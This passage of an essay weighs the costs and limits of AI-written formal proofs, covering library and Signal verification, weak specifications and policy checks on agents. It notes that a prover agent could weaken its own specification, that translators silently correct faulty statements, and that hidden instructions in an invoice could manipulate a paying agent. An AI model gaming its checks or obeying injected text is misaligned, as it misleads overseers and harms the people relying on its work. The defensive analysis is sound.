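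Someone also has to keep employing the people who can do the repairs. In May 2021, CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, disbanded the group that had built and verified seL4. It said the technology was mature and supported elsewhere, and it was moving its research towards AI. Part of the group continued at the University of New South Wales. Some former members founded Proofcraft, a company that maintains proofs for paying customers, and the seL4 Foundation brings together organisations that use the kernel.

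CSIRO's decision illustrates a difficulty with paying for M. A research agency gets credit for a breakthrough but little for repairing it years later, and companies that use the kernel benefit from the repairs whether or not they contribute. The decision is not direct evidence about M, because CSIRO didn't say that upkeep had become too expensive.

### Cheap proofs for small programs

A language model can write plausible nonsense, which is a serious fault in most work. It matters less in proofs because, as Kleppmann explains, the proof checker rejects an invalid proof and makes the AI try again. If an attempt costs $1 and succeeds one time in four, a valid proof costs $4 on average, and nobody has to read the failed attempts. This works only if repeated attempts have a real chance of success, and a model may fail a thousand times on a problem beyond its ability.

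Early tools left most of the work to people and solvers. Dafny, a programming language with an SMT-based verifier, often needs users to add hints, such as a statement that stays true each time a loop repeats. Its developers say these hints have slowed adoption because few programmers know the logic behind them. In 2025 they described dafny-annotator, which uses language models and a search procedure to add hints automatically.

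In the same year, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues tested a more ambitious use of AI in *A benchmark for vericoding*. In vericoding, an AI system is given a formal specification and writes both the program and the proof. The researchers collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and tested publicly available language models on them.

| Language | Who supplies the proof steps | Specifications | Success rate |
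|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | Mostly an SMT solver, with hints from the model | 3,029 | 82% |
| Verus, a verifier for Rust | Mostly an SMT solver, with hints from the model | 2,334 | 44% |
| Lean | Mostly the model | 7,141 | 27% |

The solver explains part of Dafny's lead over Lean, but not its lead over Verus, which also uses one. Verus is newer, so models had probably seen fewer examples of it. The three sets also contained different problems, so the rates don't strictly rank the languages. On an easier task, in which the model received a finished Dafny program and only had to add the hints, success had risen from 68 to 96 per cent in about a year.

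Most of these problems were no bigger than a programming exercise, and verifying a real library still took a lot of work. In November 2024, AWS and the Rust Foundation opened a contest to verify the standard library of the Rust programming language. Rust's compiler rules out most memory errors, but it can't check code that programmers mark as "unsafe", and the standard library contains thousands of unsafe functions. In the previous three years, users had reported 57 faults in the library that could break Rust's safety guarantees.

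The organisers divided the work into separate challenges, many with a cash prize, and accepted proofs from several tools. A prize of $10,000 pays for about two weeks of a specialist's time at the wage used here, so it would attract people who could finish quickly or who wanted to demonstrate a tool. The organisers also required the proofs to run automatically whenever the library changed, which reveals a broken proof the same day but doesn't repair it.

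Category Labs' *Finding bugs that frontier models miss* describes a proof that took four person-weeks in July 2025, or about $19,000. The company, which develops blockchain software, proved in Rocq, for a model of its design, that any accepted transaction can pay its fees. Category Labs notes that AI agents were then much less effective than they later became.

The AI-written, verified version of zlib followed in early 2026. In *Signal Shot*, de Moura stresses that a general-purpose AI system with no special training in theorem proving produced it. He concludes that the remaining barrier is the readiness of the surrounding tools, not the AI's ability.

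### How a fuzz test becomes a theorem

In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic and Theorem, a start-up that sells formal verification, applied the method to widely used software. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code in 123 open-source libraries.

All the libraries came from OSS-Fuzz, a free Google service that tests open-source software by fuzzing. A fuzzer sends a program huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and waits for a crash. It needs a harness, a short program that passes a string of bytes to the library.

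cJSON, a small C library for reading and writing the JSON data format, has a harness of this kind. The harness takes four settings from the first four bytes and asks cJSON to read the rest as JSON. If cJSON succeeds, the harness has it write the data out again as text, then frees the memory. A fuzzer can try billions of inputs in this way, but there are more than 10²⁴ different inputs of just ten bytes.

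To turn this test into a theorem, engineers first compile the harness and the library into a single program. They also need a mathematical model of the processor and the operating system, which defines what each instruction does. The theorem then reads:

for every input b smaller than 64 MB, every run of the program on b ends in a normal exit

A normal exit rules out crashes, memory-safety errors and failed assertions. Claude wrote the proofs, and Rocq's kernel checked them against these statements.

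One step in a proof about cJSON would deal with nested lists. When cJSON reaches an opening bracket, its reading routine calls itself to read the contents. Each call uses a little more of the stack, a limited area of memory, so a file with a million opening brackets might exhaust it. To prevent this, cJSON rejects input nested more than 1,000 levels deep, and the proof has to show that 1,000 levels fit on the stack. If each level used at most 200 bytes, for example, they would need at most 200,000 bytes, well within a stack of 8 million. A fuzzer might never produce a file nested deeply enough to test this.

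The maintainers had already written the harnesses, so S, the cost of the specification, was close to zero for each library. But the resulting guarantee is fairly weak. The theorem would still hold if cJSON read every 10 as 11, and it covers only the functions that the harness calls.

### What the library proofs cover

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs covered 239 entry points, each with its own harness, and took a few weeks. They total 180 million lines (Smith, *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, 2026), an average of about 750,000 per entry point. No team of people could have written them by hand in that time. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of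 proof, or about 33 per instruction.

OpenNET adds that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. These findings are useful even to people who distrust the proofs, because anyone can run the input that triggers a bug.

The total of 123 includes only successes. EconoTimes reports that Anthropic is also publishing the specifications of targets that it couldn't prove. Some other targets needed code changes before they could be proved, so their proofs don't cover the versions that people had already installed. Users of those libraries get the guarantee only after the maintainers accept the correction and the users update.

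The machine model narrows the guarantee further, because it covers only a RISC-V processor running one thread of a self-contained program, with a fixed memory budget and simplified Linux behaviour. RISC-V's small, regular instruction set makes it easier to model than the x86 processors in most servers and PCs. Most Linux systems also use glibc, a more complicated standard C library than the one in Anthropic's experiment.

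In *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, Leip (2026) reports that a function that compares two strings takes 14 instructions in the simpler library on RISC-V. The glibc version used on Leip's x86 machine takes 316, with 45 jumps instead of four. A simple C program on x86 also executes about ten times as many different instructions before it reaches the programmer's own code.

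Leip's team, at the security firm Zellic and its partner V12, started in mid-September 2026. By the end of October it had proved a security property for complete runs of one x86 program, assuming a particular model of the processor. Both companies want to sell this kind of work, but others can easily check the instruction counts. The counts suggest that the RISC-V results understate how much work the same proofs would take on the machines people use.

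OpenNET reports that Claude also proved a stronger kind of property in Anthropic's experiments, namely that the zlib code in the Linux kernel follows the published standard for its data format. Such a proof would rule out wrong answers as well as crashes, but someone first had to write the standard in formal terms.

### Separating the writer of the specification from the prover

In November 2026, Google DeepMind verified much more demanding properties of a single library, libsignal, which encrypts messages for the Signal app. The properties proved in *AlphaProof Code* (Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues, 2026) include forward secrecy, which means that a thief who steals a user's current keys can't use them to read earlier messages, and post-compromise security, which means that a conversation can become secret again after such a theft.

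Their system has three parts. One agent writes the specification in Lean with guidance from people, who must approve it. A team of other agents then searches for proofs without human help. A gatekeeper accepts a proof only if Lean's kernel checks it against the approved specification. This prevents the provers from making their task easier by weakening the specification, which a single agent doing all the work could do.

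The provers wrote about 6.5 million lines, which rest on about 26,000 lines that people have to trust. The trusted lines are the specifications and a model of the 64-bit ARM processor, the kind in most phones. Because the ratio is 250 to 1, spending shifts to reviewing the trusted part. If a specialist could review 100 trusted lines an hour, at $125 an hour, one careful reading would take 260 hours and cost $32,500. At 20 lines an hour, it would cost $162,500. Reading all 6.5 million lines at the faster rate would take more than 30 years, but the kernel makes that unnecessary. Tolmach and Klaus therefore see specification and modelling as the bottleneck now that proofs are getting cheaper.

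EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the proofs cover a test program for one-to-one messaging, not all of libsignal. *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* lists further omissions, including group chats, the phone apps, key generation and side channels (leaks through things like timing). The work found no new flaws in the code it covered, so it is unclear how much risk the proofs removed. Signal's engineers had already been unusually careful, so Δp, the cut in the probability of a failure, may be smaller than for an average library.

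### The price of a line written by AI

Line counts are a poor measure of work, partly because AI systems can produce long proofs of simple facts. Published counts also vary. *Formal Verification of Signal's Protocol with Gemini* (Kohli and Chaudhuri, 2026) reports "over three million lines" for the same project that the technical report puts at 6.5 million. *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* (Keles, 2026) refers to a billion lines for the library proofs, while others give 180 million.

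The amount of computation is a better basis for a price, and Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* gives a figure. Claude wrote a 13-million-line Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces. At an assumed price of $50 per million tokens, the proof cost about $300,000, or 2.3 cents per line, compared with $25 per line for the seL4 proof.

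The thousandfold difference is only a rough guide. It leaves out the cost of the computers that ran Lean, the text the agents read and the researchers' time. Part of the saving came from how the agents were organised. At first they lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively, but they succeeded after the researchers moved them to a platform that recorded which theorems depended on which, so that they could work in parallel and reuse one another's results.

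At 2.3 cents a line, the 600,000-line proof for a program of 18,000 instructions would cost about $14,000. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, $140,000 would pay for about half a year of one specialist's work. The proof of seL4 took 20 person-years of such work, though it established far more about the code.

Small groups can now try to verify large programs. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, used an AI model to copy CPython, the program that runs most Python code, into Lean one function at a time. An agent tested each copy against the real program on tens of thousands of inputs before trying to prove anything, and a second agent then had to approve the result. By November they had covered 16 per cent of CPython in 613,318 lines, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. They also had 418 bug reports, about 55 of which described ways ordinary Python code could crash the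 interpreter or corrupt memory. These bugs would have been found even if the project had stopped there, so part of the gain doesn't depend on finishing.

### Whether upkeep gets cheaper too

If AI can write a proof, it can presumably also repair one. Suppose a product has 12 releases a year, and each requires redoing 17 per cent of the proof, as the change to seL4 did. Annual upkeep would then cost about twice as much as the original proof. That is about $10 million a year for a $5 million proof, which would rule out monthly releases, but about $29,000 for a $14,000 proof.

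Proofs about compiled code may need more repairs than that. A new version of the compiler can rearrange thousands of instructions, even if the programmer hasn't changed a line. In the worst case the AI would have to start again with every release, and the $14,000 proof would cost $168,000 a year. A maker that ships for both x86 and ARM would need two sets of proofs. Proofs about source code avoid most of this, but they add the compiler to the trusted base.

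A maker also comes to depend on AI to repair its proofs. The engineers who wrote seL4's proofs could explain them to their successors, while nobody has read most of a 600,000-line proof that Claude wrote. This dependence hardly matters as long as good models remain available at a low price. There is no record yet to judge by, because the library and Signal proofs were only a few weeks old in early December 2026 and had been through few releases.

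### Sharing the bill for a library

The libraries in OSS-Fuzz are attractive targets partly because so many other programs use them. Theorem has projected that verifying the encryption library OpenSSL would cost about $220,000. Split equally among the some 16,000 software packages that depend on OpenSSL, each package's share would be $13.75. If OpenSSL has about half a million lines of code, the price is 44 cents per line.

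The users of a shared library could afford the proof together, but none of them has reason to pay for it alone. Suppose the proof would save the makers of each dependent package $50 in expected losses. Together they would save $800,000, nearly four times its cost. But no single maker would spend $220,000 to save $50, and each would get the verified library free if somebody else paid. The volunteers who maintain such libraries bear almost none of the losses, so s, the maker's share of the losses, is close to zero for them.

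A foundation, a government or a very large user could pay on behalf of everyone. In *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, astrangeattractor regards proofs of widely used codebases of under 200,000 lines as one of the less risky ways to spend such money, but adds that funders should have concrete plans for getting people to adopt the verified code. Without adoption, the proof would protect nobody, because the 16,000 packages would keep using the old version.

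Theorem also estimates that verifying most of one software ecosystem would cost $134 million. That is about 600 times Theorem's price for OpenSSL, or the cost of 27 proofs like seL4's at the wage used here. The estimate assumes that AI capability doubles every two months.

The effect of that assumption depends on how long the buyer is willing to wait. Suppose that each doubling halves the price of a given proof. With a doubling time of d months, the price after t months is the starting price multiplied by 2^(−t/d). Suppose also that Theorem's figures depend on one year of progress. With a doubling every two months, the price halves six times in that year, so it falls by a factor of 64. The table changes only the doubling time.

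| Capability doubles every | Fall in price over a year | OpenSSL | Share per dependent package | Most of the ecosystem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 64-fold | $220,000 | $14 | $134 million |
| 3 months | 16-fold | $880,000 | $55 | $536 million |
| 4 months | 8-fold | $1.8 million | $110 | $1.1 billion |
| 6 months | 4-fold | $3.5 million | $220 | $2.1 billion |
| 12 months | 2-fold | $7 million | $440 | $4.3 billion |

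A doubling time of four months instead of two makes everything eight times as expensive. With only six months of progress, the same change would raise the cost for the ecosystem less than threefold, to about $380 million. OpenSSL might be worth verifying at the cost in every row, because so much depends on it. Verifying a library with 20 dependent packages would be much harder to justify, since even $220,000 would come to $11,000 per dependent package.

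The price may not fall as fast as capability grows, either. A model that can complete tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily complete the old ones at half the cost. Some of the work also needs people. Suppose $50,000 of the $220,000 for OpenSSL pays specialists to review the specification, and only the other $170,000 falls with progress in AI. After another 64-fold fall, the proof would cost less than $3,000, but the total would still be about $53,000.

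Theorem sells this kind of verification, so it benefits if potential customers believe the price is low and falling. Its estimate is also based on little experience, because the largest comparable project used a simplified machine and proved only that programs don't crash. A fixed-price contract to verify OpenSSL on x86 would be better evidence, since Theorem would lose money if its estimate were too low.

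## What a proof leaves unproved: specifications, models and checkers

Cheaper proofs do little to lower S, the cost of writing the specification and checking that it means what its users intended. In the OpenSSL example, once AI has made the proof cheap, reviewing the specification accounts for almost the whole cost. *How Powerful are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (2026) treats the cost of writing specifications as the fundamental constraint on adoption.

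A company can lower S by writing a weaker specification, and the proof checker will still accept a valid proof of it. At worst, the proof is vacuous, meaning that it is valid but establishes nothing useful about the program, because the statement it proves is too weak or depends on premises that can never hold.

### Three gaps between a proof and a working program

The specification may not match what the user wanted. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate this with a program that searches a sorted list. It must return the first position of a given number, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is absent. They show four ways to get the specification wrong:

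| Flaw | Test that exposes it | Effect on verification |
|---|---|---|
| Each number must be larger than the last | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | The proof covers no list with repeated numbers |
| The list may be unsorted | It accepts the list 3, 2, 3 | A program that relies on sorting fails |
| The answer must be a position in the list | It rejects −1 when 24 is absent | Every correct program fails |
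| Any position that holds the number will do | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first appears at position 1 | A wrong program can pass |

People soon notice when a specification requires too much of a program, because a correct program fails verification. A specification that excludes valid inputs or permits wrong answers is more dangerous, because verification succeeds and nobody has a reason to recheck the specification.

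The model may not match the code. For *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language*, Dubray (2026) asked Claude Fable 5 to write a model of the spinlock in the Asterinas operating system. A spinlock makes one thread of a program wait in a loop until another releases a shared resource. The model satisfied the rule that two threads may never hold the lock at once. Dubray then set the model to states recorded from the real system and replayed the next step. In all 11 steps where the real system released the lock, the model left it held. The model did release the lock when run from its own starting state, so exploring the model alone could not reveal the mismatch.

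The trusted base may contain a fault. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes one in Lean's runtime, which fuzzing the AI-written zlib exposed. To store n bytes, the runtime reserved 24 + n bytes of memory, but it computed that sum as a 64-bit number, which wraps round to zero at 2⁶⁴. A 156-byte ZIP file that falsely declared a size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes therefore made the runtime reserve only 23 bytes. Data read into that space could then overwrite neighbouring memory. Every version of Lean up to April 2026 had this fault, so even programs proved correct ran on a faulty runtime.

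The tester had removed the theorems and documentation to hide the existence of the proofs from the AI agent running the fuzzers. Even so, the agent's sixteen fuzzers found no memory fault in the proved code in about 19 hours. The unproved archive reader crashed because the same false size field made it try to reserve more memory than the computer had. The standard unzip program avoids this by comparing the declared size with the size of the file.

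Engineers can also enlarge the trusted base in ways that buyers are unlikely to notice. In Verus, a verifier for Rust, an "assume" statement makes the tool accept a claim without proof. *Fewer Assumptions by Design* (2026) found that such statements, and lemmas built on unverified functions, hid weakened specifications in programs that Verus still reported as verified.

### How often specifications miss the intent

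Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, reproduced an earlier system that has a language model write programs in Dafny and then translates them into Python. They used Claude Opus 4.7 to produce 1,640 solutions to 164 simple tasks, in a test where almost nobody had asked for a specification. Dafny accepted 99.1 per cent, but only 1.9 per cent of the accepted solutions had a postcondition that referred to a definition in a separate specification. Two further sets of tasks gave similar results.

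The other 98 per cent were not necessarily vacuous, because a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate definition, and Dafny still proved basic properties such as termination. The better measure is that 94.7 per cent had no postcondition at all. That shows how little "verified" can mean, but it is little evidence of how well AI can write specifications, because the prompt copied from the earlier system didn't ask for postconditions. It supplied examples that Dafny assumed during verification and checked only when the program ran.

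Vempaty and colleagues' system, VCG, requires a link to a named specification. Even so, 11.5 per cent of 1,080 fully verified solutions to one set of Rust tasks failed hidden tests, as did 14.8 per cent of 1,545 solutions to another. Weak specifications could explain these failures, but so could faulty translation into Rust or errors in the tests. In the second set, 1,316 solutions passed the tests, but only 535 of those also passed further checks, which included comparing the specification with known right and wrong answers. A program can therefore be correct even though its proof guarantees little.

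*VerusEval* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compared AI-written contracts for Rust programs with reference contracts. One task was to return a shortest list from a collection. An accepted contract required the result to have the right length but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the contract would allow the answer [9].

Verus accepted 7,081 of the programs in the study, but only 42.3 per cent of these passed all three checks on meaning. The checks looked for trivial contracts, tested contracts with right and wrong answers, and compared each contract with its reference. Only 104 programs had trivial contracts. The 42.3 per cent figure is a harsh measure because it counts as failures both contracts that demand more than the reference and comparisons that Verus couldn't prove. Verus proved that 69 per cent of the accepted contracts were at least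 as strong as their references, which matters more to someone relying on the program. The study used older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 4 Maverick.

Writing a good specification can be harder for AI than writing the program. Agarwal and colleagues gave agents 581 problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and asked only for specifications. Gemini 3.1 Pro got 77.8 per cent right, GPT-5.3-Codex 57.8 per cent and Claude Opus 4.6 51.1 per cent. When GPT-5.3-Codex was tested on 187 problems for which it had written a wrong specification, it solved 153 correctly in Python.

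Newer models do much better at a similar task in mathematics. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) had AI systems translate 227 statements from university textbooks into Lean. An agent based on GPT-5.2 produced valid Lean for 87.2 per cent of the statements, but two AI judges accepted only 57.7 per cent as faithful to the original. Human reviewers examined all 67 rejected translations and confirmed 54 as errors by majority vote.

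Zhang and colleagues later tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, which produced valid Lean in 94.3 and 96.0 per cent of cases, respectively. The judge, GPT-5.2, rejected 54 of their translations, but a closer review by other AI models found real errors in only four, so most of the rejections were mistaken. The true error rate could be higher, since nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and the models may have seen the textbooks in training.

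Even a low error rate adds up in a long specification. If each of 100 requirements had an independent 1 per cent chance of being wrong, the specification would have a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one error.

Some AI translators also hide mistakes that a proof should expose. In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) took 12,784 steps from correct mathematical solutions and made a faulty copy of each. AI systems translated both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the results. If the prover could prove the faulty version, the translator had probably changed the meaning.

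In one example, a step began from 3ˣ = 5, and changing 45 to 51 made its conclusion false. A translator called Kimina had correctly treated x as a real number in the original step, but declared it a natural number in the altered one. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, since 3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9, so the premise was impossible and any conclusion followed from it.

All four specialised translators silently corrected many errors, while four general-purpose models did so much less often. Goedel, the specialised translator that best preserved correct steps, was also the most likely to correct faulty ones. Cornish and colleagues think the corrections are a side effect of training translators to produce provable statements. A company that uses such a tool might never learn that its original requirement was wrong.

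### Models that follow the textbook

It is harder to keep a model faithful to the code when the system is larger. In *SysMoBench*, Cheng, Tang and colleagues (2025) asked AI systems to write TLA+ models of 11 real systems, then checked whether each model had valid syntax, ran without errors, matched recorded behaviour of the real system and satisfied required properties.

One test used the code for Raft in Etcd, a distributed database. Raft is a protocol for keeping copies of data in agreement. The formal model that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote had perfect syntax but matched only 7.7 per cent of the recorded kinds of action. Dubray cites later averages for leading AI models across the benchmark: nearly 100 per cent for syntax, about 46 per cent for matching the real system and 41 per cent for the required properties.

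SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+* explains that LLMs reproduce the textbook protocol but miss how the actual code splits an action into several steps. This can hide the bugs that model checking is good at finding. If a model of the earlier money transfer combines withdrawal and deposit into one step, it can't show what happens when the real program crashes between them.

Passing general checks is weak evidence that a description matches the system, even when the system is small. Dubray had four Claude models describe the Asterinas spinlock in JavaScript. All four descriptions passed the checks on syntax, execution and required properties, but they matched between 21 and 89 per cent of 28 recorded steps. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored lowest. Its description never left its first state, so it satisfied every safety rule vacuously and matched only the six steps that left the lock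 unchanged.

The form of the task made a large difference. When Dubray asked for a simpler description of how the observable state changes, all 40 models of two small systems passed every check. None of the 20 first attempts to model Etcd's Raft code passed every check.

### What an unreadable label does to a market

Suppose two firms sell similar libraries, and labeling them "formally verified" brings each firm $100,000 in extra sales. One firm spends $80,000 on writing and auditing its specification and $30,000 on the proof, so it loses $10,000. The other spends $6,000 on a nearly empty specification and its proof, so it gains $94,000. If buyers can't tell the two products apart and the firms gain nothing else from verification, the firm that proves less makes more money. Buyers who discover this will stop paying extra for either product, as in Akerlof's used-car market.

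A verifier can accept a program whose contract is too weak to be useful, even when nobody is cheating. Wang and colleagues compared two ways of generating contracts with GPT-4o. Verus accepted 77.0 per cent of the programs from AutoVerus and 73.4 per cent from StarVerus, so a buyer who looked only at acceptance would choose AutoVerus. But about one in eight of the AutoVerus contracts allowed any output, compared with about one in 250 for StarVerus. The comparison is a little unfair to AutoVerus, because it was designed to prove contracts supplied by someone else and the researchers had adapted it to write its own.

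Feedback from the checker can have a similar effect. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, letting the GPT-5.2 agent see Lean's error messages raised the share of valid translations by 49.3 percentage points on average. But Lean can't check whether a translation keeps the textbook's meaning, and translations that the judges did not accept as faithful made up 22.1 of those points.

Expert buyers such as RATP can read the specification and demand a better one. Other buyers would need rules requiring labels that show how strong the claim is.

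### Ways to audit a specification

Supporters of formal verification often reply that people can check the specification because it is far shorter than the code. This is true of many large systems. In Cheng and colleagues' study, AI wrote 385 lines of TLA+ to model Etcd's 2,159 lines of Raft code. But for a 186-line mutex (a lock), the model took 219 lines.

A short specification may also omit something important. A compressor that left every file unchanged would satisfy the main zlib theorem, since decompression would still return the original. The project also has theorems about parts of the compression format, so a reviewer needs to consider these together with the main theorem.

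Short statements can also be easy to misread. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) gives the example of a theorem that a function f reaches a maximum, meaning that some x satisfies f(y) ≤ f(x) for every y. If the translator swaps the order and writes that every y has some x with f(y) ≤ f(x), the statement is true of any function, because x can be y itself.

Human approval of a specification therefore helps but doesn't guarantee that the specification is correct. AlphaProof Code's gatekeeper prevents the provers from weakening an approved specification, but it can't correct one that people approved by mistake. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers often disagreed. In one translation, a non-empty set of square matrices contains the identity matrix if it is closed under products and inverses. Lean's mathematical library defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as zero, so the set containing only the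 zero matrix is a counterexample. The three reviewers gave this translation 10, 5 and 2 out of 10.

AI reviewers also make mistakes. When GPT-5.3-Codex judged its own specifications in Agarwal and colleagues' study, it approved 49 of 191 that tests had shown to be wrong. Running specifications on examples is more reliable, provided the examples include wrong answers. A specification that accepts everything would pass if every example were correct. Agarwal and colleagues took many of their examples from attempts by Codeforces competitors to break one another's programs. Without the invalid inputs and wrong answers, GPT-5.3-Codex would have scored 77 per cent instead of 58.

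Planted bugs can show whether a specification is strong enough. If an engineer puts a bug into the program and the proof still succeeds, the specification doesn't rule out that bug. Wang and colleagues instead planted changes in specifications to measure how many their tests would detect. The tests detected 771 of 943 changes, or 82 per cent. They detected 334 of the 415 changes that weakened what the program had to guarantee, missing almost one in five. The reference contracts behind the tests weren't reliable either. Reviewers found probable defects in 36 of the 61 suspicious ones they examined.

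A simpler test can catch impossible premises. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes a tool that replaces a theorem's conclusion with a meaningless placeholder and reruns the proof. If the proof still works, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the premises contradict each other. The developers added this check after finding contradictory premises in a theorem that had passed an earlier review of its meaning.

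Automatic checks like this remove the worst cases but can't show that a statement is right. *Verified but Vacuous* describes a check that takes less than 10 milliseconds and requires a postcondition to use a named definition, but a definition that is always true would pass. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) began by accepting any Lean file that compiled, and all five files in its first run were empty. It then added safeguards one after another, and each let through a new kind of failure.

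Mechanical translation from code to model addresses a different gap. In Cheng and colleagues' tests, an agent that translated Etcd's Raft code statement by statement raised Claude Sonnet 4's score for matching the real system from 7.7 to 15.4 per cent. That is still poor, but the agent used a language model to translate, so the result isn't a fair test of a fully mechanical method. Proofs about compiled code, like those for the open-source libraries, don't need a separate model of the program, but they still need a model of the processor. None of these methods supplies the specification, because a perfect translation of faulty code reproduces its faults.

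Even weak specifications and imperfect models can help engineers find bugs. The AI-written models in Cheng and colleagues' study often matched the real code poorly but still reproduced known bugs in five systems, though finding new bugs would be stronger evidence. A maker can reasonably pay for this work just to find bugs, but finding them doesn't justify telling customers that the remaining code is correct. The maker should also compare the cost with that of fuzzing, which found the fault in Lean's runtime over a weekend.

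## What is verified in AI output today, and why

A proof needs a specification, and much of what AI systems produce is hard or impossible to specify.

| AI output | What people can prove now | What remains unproved |
|---|---|---|
| Code with a clear contract | The code meets the contract for every input | The contract describes what users need |
| Everyday application code | Selected properties, such as the absence of crashes | The whole program does what its users want |
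| Agent actions | No action breaks the written rules | A permitted action is wise |
| Free-text advice | A statement agrees with a formal version of a rulebook | The translation into logic is right |
| The model's own behaviour | Narrow properties of small neural networks | A large language model is honest or harmless |

### Code with a clear contract

Compression, cryptography and file formats suit verification because a published standard, or a simple test such as recovering the original file, defines the right answer. Tools for programming languages often have such a definition too. In slides from June, Lean (2026) describes how Ilya Sergey of the National University of Singapore verified the borrow checker of Move, a language for smart contracts. A borrow checker rejects programs that could misuse references to data, for example by deleting a value that another part of the program still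 uses.

The work came to 39,000 lines of Lean and took 27 working days. It would have taken an estimated five to six months without AI, though nobody did the same work without AI to compare. Claude repaired broken proofs and filled in routine cases. Sergey still had to find new proof strategies, and working out how to reason about calls between functions took two days.

AI can also write the program along with the proof, as it did for the Lean version of zlib. OpenNET reports that in Anthropic's experiments, AI used Rust to write an interpreter for part of Python, and the researchers examined it with Verus.

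### Everyday application code

Engineers have much less to check an online shop's program against. Suppose a customer with a $100 order has a $20 voucher and a 10 per cent discount. The customer pays $72 if the program subtracts the voucher first and $70 if it applies the discount first. Engineers could prove that the price never falls below zero or rises above the list price, but both versions satisfy those rules. Only the shop's owners can decide which price is right, and they may never have thought about it.

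Programs that break such unwritten rules have logic bugs. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains that these bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. The paper tested four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest methods worked best. A company that only wants to find logic bugs may therefore not need formal verification.

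Other properties, such as never reading past the end of an array, apply to almost any program. Even these can depend on assumptions that the programmer left unstated. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Model Checking*, give an example adapted from VibeOS, an AI-written project. One of its functions reads four bytes from memory without checking that four bytes are there. Their system, BMC-Agent, deals with it in five steps:

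1. An AI agent proposes a contract, which requires only that the memory address isn't null.
2. A model checker finds a case that meets this contract but has fewer than four readable bytes.
3. The system checks whether any caller in the program could produce that case. None could, because the callers check the length of the data first.
4. The agent tightens the contract to require four readable bytes.
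5. The model checker proves the function safe under the new contract, which the system then uses to check the callers.

Other programs can also call this function, and it would still read too far if one passed only two bytes. Whether that is a bug depends on the function's contract with outside callers, which isn't clear from the code.

An agent that works out a contract from the code may also mistake an error for the intended behaviour. BMC-Agent reduces this risk by looking at how other parts of the program use each function. It found confirmed defects in heavily tested software, but its guarantees apply only up to chosen limits. For example, if the checker follows a loop for ten rounds, it can miss a fault in the eleventh.

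### An agent that pays invoices

An AI agent acts through tools that do things such as make payments, change databases or send emails. A policy check tests each proposed action against written rules before the tool carries it out. Cedar, AWS's language for access rules, can express such rules, and its releases depend on proofs in Lean. In December 2025 AWS introduced a preview of this kind of check in AgentCore, its service for running agents.

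Suppose a company lets an agent pay invoices from approved suppliers, up to a total of 5,000 dollars a day. The rule in Cedar could read:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"invoices",
  action == Action::"pay",
  resource in PayeeList::"approved"
) when {
  context.amount > 0 &&
  context.spentToday + context.amount <= 5000
};
```

The agent reads an invoice and proposes a call to the payment tool. A gateway between the agent and the tool intercepts the call and sends Cedar an authorization request. The request contains the agent, the action, the payee, the amount and the day's total so far. Cedar allows the request if at least one "permit" rule matches and no "forbid" rule does. The gateway then passes the call to the payment tool or refuses it.

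If the agent has already spent 3,200 dollars that day, its next four proposals might turn out as follows:

| Proposed payment | Total if paid | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| $1,500 to Acme Paper, an approved payee | $4,700 | Allowed |
| $400 to Acme Paper | $5,100 | Refused: over the limit |
| $200 to Delta Supplies, not on the list | $4,900 | Refused: payee not approved |
| $300 to Birch Cleaning, an approved payee, for work it never did | $5,000 | Allowed |

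Cedar allows the last payment because the rule doesn't check whether anyone did the work. The agent may have misread the invoice, or the invoice may have contained hidden instructions meant to manipulate the agent. Even so, under the rule a completely misled agent could pay out at most $100,000 over 20 working days, all of it to approved payees. This caps L, the size of the loss in the adoption inequality.

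An instruction in the agent's prompt can't enforce such a limit, because the language model may not follow it or other input may override it. Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) argues more generally that because agents are nondeterministic, formal methods could provide boundaries that the agents can't guarantee.

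#### Proving properties of the rules

A policy check decides one request at a time. An SMT solver can examine the rules themselves beforehand, as Zelkova does for AWS customers' access policies. The engineers ask whether the rules would allow any request that pays an unapproved payee or takes the day's total above 5,000 dollars. For the single rule above, the solver proves that no such request would be allowed.

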